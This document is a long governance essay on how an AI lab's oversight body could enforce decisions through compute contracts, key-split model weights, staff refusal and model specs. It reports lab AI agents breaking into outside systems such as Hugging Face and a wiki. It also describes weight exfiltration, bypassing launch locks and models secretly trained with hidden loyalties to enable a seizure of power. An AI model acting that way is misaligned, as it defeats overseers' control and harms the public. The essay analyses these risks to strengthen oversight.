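An oversight body at a lab could look for control in three places.

| What it would control | Who controls it now | How fast it works | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending on compute | Executives negotiate, directors approve | Months or years | Long contracts signed in advance, money from elsewhere |
| Rented data centres | The supplier and the lab's management | 90 days in one large contract, minutes if the supplier breaks its contract | Another supplier, or the lab's own data centres |
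| Model weights | The lab's engineers, and to some extent the companies that host them | At once, for a model not yet released | Copying the weights, or training a similar model |

Anthropic's prospectus gives unusually detailed information about chips and money. The company's trust could control spending only through the directors it chooses, and they would find most of the money already committed. By 10 November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

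Much of this is payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at about $45 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121 billion for Google. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google, it must pay the difference, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. An earlier amendment to the prospectus put total commitments at $895.4 billion and said $213.8 billion of that was conditional or could be terminated. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that only $4.3 billion of this flexible part was due in the first year.

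A board that refused every new contract starting tomorrow would therefore change little in 2027. It would be in the same position as Roosevelt's Congress, which had to decide about ships that had already sailed. Cancelling a training run would not save much money either, because the lab must pay for the chips even if they sit idle.

Investors have no quicker way to cut off the money. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing. It then sold about 956 million new shares for $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums are almost three times the first year's obligations. Some of the remaining financial pressure also works against a safety committee. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. An order that reduced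 sales might therefore also reduce Google's funding.

A board would do better to control how the lab uses the computers it already has. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A cap on research computing would therefore cover about four-fifths of that spending without affecting service to customers. Anthropic has software that assigns work to different chips across its suppliers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If raising the research quota in that software required a director's approval, a refusal would take effect the same day.

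Engineers could evade the cap by labelling research as customer use. The difference isn't always visible from outside, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, as a model does for customers. They could also split a large run into several smaller ones. The board could partly check for evasion using the suppliers' records of chip use, which the lab's staff could not edit.

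### A rival's 90-day clause

Anthropic rents some of its chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing lab xAI. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted in May, the rent was $1.25 billion a month and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

Anthropic's own prospectus describes a slower exit. According to the passages quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither company can cancel the two main agreements until January and March 2027, and only then can either give the required 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore could not lawfully take the first chips back before about April 2027. The contracts have also grown, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029.

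Musk's public statements about the clause don't bind SpaceX. In July he promised never to cut off Anthropic's access, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, he said SpaceX would gladly have the computers back but he expected the opposite (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)).

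SpaceX's finances are a better guide. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies. Losing Anthropic would therefore hurt SpaceX unless another customer quickly took the capacity. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", which is plausible while chips are scarce. Scarcity also makes a cut-off more damaging to Anthropic, which would have to bid against other buyers for replacement capacity.

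In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic* that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The monthly rent is now about two and a half times as high, and if the cost of moving rose in proportion, it would be $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but it might not find replacement chips in time. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX's capacity could end before much of the planned replacement arrives, and that some of the replacement depends on other companies' ability to borrow. For the longer term, Anthropic is leasing its own chips in dedicated data centres, partly to depend less on competitors.

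A supplier willing to risk a lawsuit can act much faster than a contract allows. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, after giving it about a day's notice. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore the site, and Parler was offline for about five weeks until it found another host. A leading AI lab would struggle to find another host because it needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

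An oversight body cannot use the clause directly, because the right to give notice belongs to SpaceX and Anthropic. But from 2027 the trust's directors could use it if they controlled Anthropic's board. A valid notice would end the rental without any help from Anthropic's engineers, because SpaceX would switch off access itself. SpaceX would then rent the chips to someone else, possibly a less careful lab. Ending the rental would also be a crude way to stop one dangerous project, since customers would lose service too, and management could spend the 90 days looking for another supplier.

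### Splitting the key

Control of model weights is closer to a permissive action link. A lab can encrypt the weights of an unreleased model and divide the key among several people, so that no one person can release the model. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key like this in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and three people each receive one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

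The number of people who must agree determines the balance between "always" and "never". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive, a safety committee member and an outside trustee each hold a share. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unreachable on a given day, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous launch.

| Shares needed | Chance that a legitimate launch is blocked | Chance that a dangerous launch goes ahead |
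|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% |

The middle row comes from adding the chance that exactly two people fail to the chance that all three do:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007.$$

A lab can accept more delay to prevent unauthorized use than a nuclear power can, because a product launch can usually wait a few days. Switching off a model that has begun to do harm cannot wait, so the safety committee would want one person to be able to do it alone. The calculation assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently. If the chief executive can persuade all three in one meeting, the third share adds very little protection.

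The lock works immediately and requires no dismissal or lawsuit, because refusing to enter a share is enough. OpenAI could adapt its existing multi-person approval for unreleased weights to work this way.

The main weakness of locking model weights is that they can be copied. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an engineer who administers that computer may be able to save an unencrypted copy. If the weights took up two terabytes, a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer them in 27 minutes. Limiting the connection to a hundredth of that speed would lengthen the transfer to 44 hours and give somebody a chance to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Stolen weights are harder to detect than a stolen warhead because the original stays in place.

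The lock is also much weaker after release. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers, so the model has to run in many places, and many people have to help withdraw it. A lab also cannot encrypt what its researchers know. A team that leaves can train a similar model if somebody gives it enough chips, as Microsoft was ready to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

### Who gains the power?

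At present, these controls mostly strengthen suppliers and engineers. Musk can eventually withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power for any reason, including to help xAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell rival models, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first. Inside the lab, the engineers who administer the servers can often bypass a lock that stops everyone else. None of these suppliers or engineers has a duty to carry out the safety committee's orders.

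A lab, its cloud company and its oversight body could sign a contract requiring the cloud company to suspend a named training run if the oversight body told it to in writing. The cloud company would not judge the reasons for the instruction, and would face a penalty for acting without one or ignoring one. It would also need some way to tell which chips the run was using. Cloud companies might accept such terms to protect themselves from blame for an accident, although one that owns shares in the lab would have reason to delay.

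Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss building the lock into the hardware, so that especially risky training runs would need the consent of several parties. They compare this to permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. A hardware lock would be harder for the lab's engineers to remove, but it would give the chip's designer and whoever issues the codes a great deal of power over every lab that used it. An oversight body would then also have to worry about whether they would obey its orders.

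If a model cannot be launched without a key, and an oversight committee holds a share of that key, far fewer people have to obey the committee's order to hold back a launch. The committee's own member has to refuse to use the share, and the few engineers who maintain the lock must not have built a way around it. The committee still cannot make anyone repair a flawed model.

The committee can check on those engineers. It could pay outside specialists to look for unlocked copies and for accounts that can bypass the key. It could also withhold approval from a harmless update without warning and see whether the update goes out anyway.

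## Do staff weaken oversight or hold it up, and what changes as AI does their work?

OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023, but much of the board's evidence against Altman had come from two senior employees, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever. Employees are often the first to know what management hasn't told its overseers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). During those months, anyone at OpenAI who knew could in principle have told the safety committee.

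### When may an officer refuse?

An American officer must disobey a plainly illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. Refusal can also protect the bodies that check a leader. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to have the members dragged out and that he did not pass on the order. Within hours, the members voted to end martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that commanders who refused orders that night probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

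Whether such officers are shirking, in Feaver's sense, depends on who their principal is. They failed the president but served the constitution and the parliament that could lawfully overrule him. Likewise, an engineer who stalls when the chief executive tells her to launch a model is shirking if the order is proper, but doing her job if the safety committee has vetoed the launch.

Scholars disagree more about orders that are lawful but foolish. Under Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong, officers may argue in private but must then obey. In *Resign in Protest?* (2017), he opposed resigning to fight a policy, because threatening to resign turns advice into pressure. A president who had faced such threats would probably choose more compliant generals and tell them less.

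James Dubik, a retired American lieutenant general, defended principled resignation in the same debate. He argued that senior officers share moral responsibility for how a war is fought because they send people to die in it. In his view, an officer who believes the government is wasting those lives, and has failed to persuade it, may decline to take part. Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, went further in *Breaking Ranks* (2010), arguing that officers should disobey a lawful order if it would probably harm the country, the armed forces or their subordinates and its benefits would not clearly outweigh that harm.

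Milburn's test would permit too much, since nearly every officer who strongly opposes an order believes it will do more harm than good. MacArthur believed this in Korea. Dubik's position is easier to reconcile with civilian control, because an officer who resigns quietly leaves the decision with the government, which can appoint someone else. General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, retired early in 1997 after losing confidence in the defence secretary's handling of a dispute. He asked to retire before the secretary announced the decision, so that nobody would mistake his departure for a protest.

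Feaver's principle is weaker at a lab because nobody elected its directors, but his practical warning still applies. OpenAI's directors feared resistance in 2023 and kept their plan secret. Dubik's distinction is also useful for separating an engineer who withdraws her own labour from a model she thinks is dangerous from employees who try to make the directors' decision for them by threatening to leave together unless the directors resign.

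### Four thousand signatures at Google

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

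The signers made up about 5 per cent of Google's workforce, compared with more than 90 per cent at OpenAI in 2023. They succeeded partly because giving in cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, an amount Google's parent company earned about every 43 minutes in 2017, although executives had hoped it would lead to much more. Google could also have lost researchers whom its rivals wanted if it had not given in.

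The result did not last. Other contractors took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its software. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in 2026 Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over how freely the Pentagon could use the company's models. The staff had changed a decision in 2018 but had created nothing that could enforce it later. Google could change its principles without outside approval, and the employees who had signed in 2018 would have had to organise again to oppose a change.

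### A petition and a resignation

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Unlike the staff who signed the 2023 letter, these signers did not threaten to quit. They wanted a government to restrain all the labs at once, which no single lab's staff could bring about by quitting.

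Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

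Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Giving up that money made his warning more believable, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but feared it would later. His resignation is therefore much stronger evidence of what a well-placed employee expected than of anything Anthropic had done.

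Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed in his job. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon used both exit and voice, while Hubinger used only voice. Hubinger can still see test results and argue about them. Coxon can speak more freely, but he will know less each month about what the lab is building.

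Coxon's resignation brought three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). The speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had dismissed such warnings as a "hoax" a few weeks earlier. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

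It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI had announced a pause in some of its training three weeks before he resigned, and both labs had already disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. He probably drew more attention to a problem already in the news. What followed was mostly voluntary, so it added little to any oversight body's ability to enforce its orders.

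### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

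OpenAI says the three broke its rules on information. It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and it gave no details.

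The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for a press article about a model design that might be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work. They wrote that Korbak had followed the policies "as they then stood", while the company was still writing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni had told his managers what he was doing, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

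Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions a rumour about a memo to the board, which the three say nobody raised with them before dismissing them.

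They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. The letter ends with the staff's 2023 slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who sees its designs and its executives' email, and it may have reasons not to publish personnel files. The researchers' letter confirms that Wang opened the email and that Balesni shared documents outside the company. But the letter also describes rules that were still being written, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "clear policies". Korbak says he was told only verbally that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. Both sides could be partly right if the three researchers broke rules that their managers had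 not been enforcing. The dated text of the policies and copies of what the researchers sent to METR would settle much of the argument.

The committee could ask for those documents, and it has good reason to, because it depends on people like these three to tell it when management's account is incomplete. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may stop passing on legitimate concerns. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the rules it now applies, without revealing anything about individuals.

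A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said that HR had earlier given him an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board, according to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his firing. If his account of the warning is accurate, OpenAI reprimanded an employee for informing the board that was legally in charge of the company.

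### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, but much of what worries lab staff is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a 2024 open letter claiming a "right to warn". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage, and he kept the shares.

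California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An engineer who notices a danger outside her job doesn't get this protection, though older laws might cover her if she reports a crime.

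The protection also depends on who receives the warning. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, explains that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not people who go to the press or a private organisation such as METR. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't cover that, and he has a point, because a company would otherwise struggle to stop an employee from giving its designs to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. European law goes further and can protect someone who goes public about a breach of the law when there is an imminent danger to the public, or when the authorities have failed to act.

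OpenAI's structure may create a further gap. California protects employees who report internally to a person with authority over them or to a colleague who can investigate. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he may be neither. A court would probably want to protect someone who warned him, since the nonprofit controls the company, but an engineer deciding whether to write to him would presumably want more certainty.

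Even a protected employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Employers usually have some other complaint about a person they want to remove, and sometimes the complaint is true.

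### A review body that can only embarrass

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a researcher who left Google DeepMind, would let employees learn when leaders overrule an internal safety body. The body's seven members would review government contracts that might involve autonomous targeting or the mass profiling of individuals. At least four would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to governments. The body would normally have ten business days to decide whether a contract met the company's standards.

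The reviewers could not block a contract that failed their review. The company's chief scientist or chief executive would have to correct the problem or explain in writing why the contract should go ahead anyway. Each year, all AI employees would receive a report of how many times leaders had overridden the reviewers. An employee assigned to a project could ask about its status, and if leaders had overridden an adverse finding, she could refuse to work on it without losing her job.

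These rules were designed after Google weakened its 2018 principles. To change the review body's mandate or structure, the company would have to give AI employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings against it. A determined chief executive could still make the change, but employees would have time to object first. DeepMind Health's reviewers had no such protection when Google closed their panel. The proposed body's one real decision-making power would be to block the removal of systems that monitor how customers use the models.

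Employees would learn little from a count of overrides about how serious each one was, and the company's lawyers would keep the discussions confidential. The count may be useful mainly because every employee would see the same number and know that colleagues had seen it too, so the proposal depends almost entirely on whether leaders fear their staff. The published count of signatures at OpenAI in 2023 gave employees the same kind of shared knowledge.

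### When a lab needs fewer people

Lab leaders may soon have less to fear from their staff as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

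These figures do not mean that the lab could run without its engineers, who increasingly direct the work and check the results. For a while, automation may even make the remaining staff more powerful. If one engineer directs work that forty-five used to do, losing her could stop much more of it. That changes once the models can also direct and check the work, because another engineer or another copy of the model can then take over.

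The earlier example of mass refusal shows how much this matters. The board valued its order at 100 units, dismissing $n$ people did it $n(n+1)/2$ units of harm, and fourteen engineers who refused together were safe. Suppose that automation reduces the harm from each dismissal to a fraction $k$ of what it was. The board will then dismiss everyone who refuses as long as

$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \le 100.$$

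| Harm from each dismissal, compared with before | Number who must refuse together to be safe |
|---|---|
| The same | 14 |
| A quarter | 28 |
| A tenth | 45 |
| A hundredth | 141 |

The lab will probably also employ fewer people by then. Suppose it has 40 engineers and each dismissal does a tenth of the old harm. The board could then dismiss all of them, for a total harm of 82, and still be better off, so a promise to leave together would not protect them.

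A board in OpenAI's position in 2023 would welcome AI that could do the staff's work, because the company could then keep running even if 700 people left. But the board would need to control the models. If the chief executive decided what they did and held the passwords, he could keep the lab running without his engineers after the board dismissed him, and the board could no longer hope that their leaving would stop him. The board would also lose most of the people who might have warned it about him.

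In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected labs to use their best models first to automate their own research, where outsiders cannot see them. They feared that a company could gain a great deal of power this way before anyone noticed. They proposed that each lab set up a board to oversee the internal use of its models, with limits on which employees may use them for what and a technical team to monitor them. Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a co-author.

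### Coups that need few conspirators

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same reasoning to governments. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to go along. Soldiers have to fight or at least stay in their barracks, and officials have to keep the state running. Any of them can refuse, as the conscripts in Algeria did in 1961. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, a small group or even one person could seize power without those people's consent.

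Such a group could gain this power in three ways. First, a head of state might openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Second, someone at an AI lab might secretly train models to serve him, and his influence would spread if other organisations, including the armed forces, used those models. A lab that uses one generation of models to build the next could also pass on the hidden loyalty. Third, a few people might have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

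Davidson and colleagues recommend that models refuse to help with coups, and that labs and governments check models for hidden loyalties and record how people use the most capable ones. They also want several independent parties, rather than just one, to have access to the strongest models. For the armed forces, this would mean not letting one person command a large number of autonomous weapons.

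The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps are uncertain. A coup in the near future would still need people to hold buildings, because armies have few machines that can do it. The government, rival labs and foreign states would have their own capable AI for defense. A hidden loyalty in a model would have to survive testing by everyone who used it. These obstacles make a large, well-armed democracy the hardest place to seize power suddenly, but they weaken as armies automate.

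Overturning a board's decision at an AI lab would take much less than a coup, because it would not require weapons or a national following. A dismissed chief executive would need enough labour to keep the models running and the customers paying for a few weeks, while his lawyers disputed the dismissal and the directors looked for someone to enforce it. Forethought, which published the argument about coups, notes that the same reasoning applies to companies.

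### Whose instructions does the model follow?

Feaver's calculation is hard to apply to AI systems. A model has no pension to lose and no rival employer to join, so a board can't deter it the way it might deter an engineer. How a model acts when its overseers disagree depends mainly on how the lab trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing the behaviour they want from their models.

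Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, deals more directly with misconduct at the top. It gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when the people entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that an employee is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. It should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. The same applies if the official processes themselves engage in extreme misconduct.

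Anthropic also worries that AI could let people seize power without willing accomplices. It wants Claude to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But for now it asks Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as their foundation. Under the new version, its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The 2025 version ranked OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. It also told models not to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that a model should not bypass its overseers,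 but Anthropic gives much more explicit instructions for when those overseers are themselves acting improperly.

Neither approach settles a dispute between a chief executive and a board. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee forbids a launch and the chief executive tells the company's AI agents to go ahead. Under OpenAI's approach, "OpenAI" sets the boundaries and humans exercise the oversight, but both the committee and the chief executive fit that description. Anthropic's phrase "official processes" is more helpful, because a chief executive who defies a valid board decision is presumably acting outside them. Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify whether an instruction from the Long-Term Benefit Trust would count, or who decides whether a decision was valid if the two sides disagree. Launching a product is also such ordinary work that a model might not treat the instruction as suspicious.

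A model also can't easily tell a real order from a forged one. An email that appears to come from the safety committee might come from a hacker or a rival. The lab could give the committee a digital signature that only its members could use, and train its models to stop work on a release when they received a signed halt order. The models would not have to judge who was right. A committee that misused this power could delay a product, but it could not make the models do anything else.

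Whoever trains the models could still remove the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers the versions of Claude offered for general access, but the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. A chief executive might use a specialised model for the most important work, or have a small team retrain the general-access one. Stopping this would require separate control of the training systems, or an engineer on that team who was willing to tell the committee.
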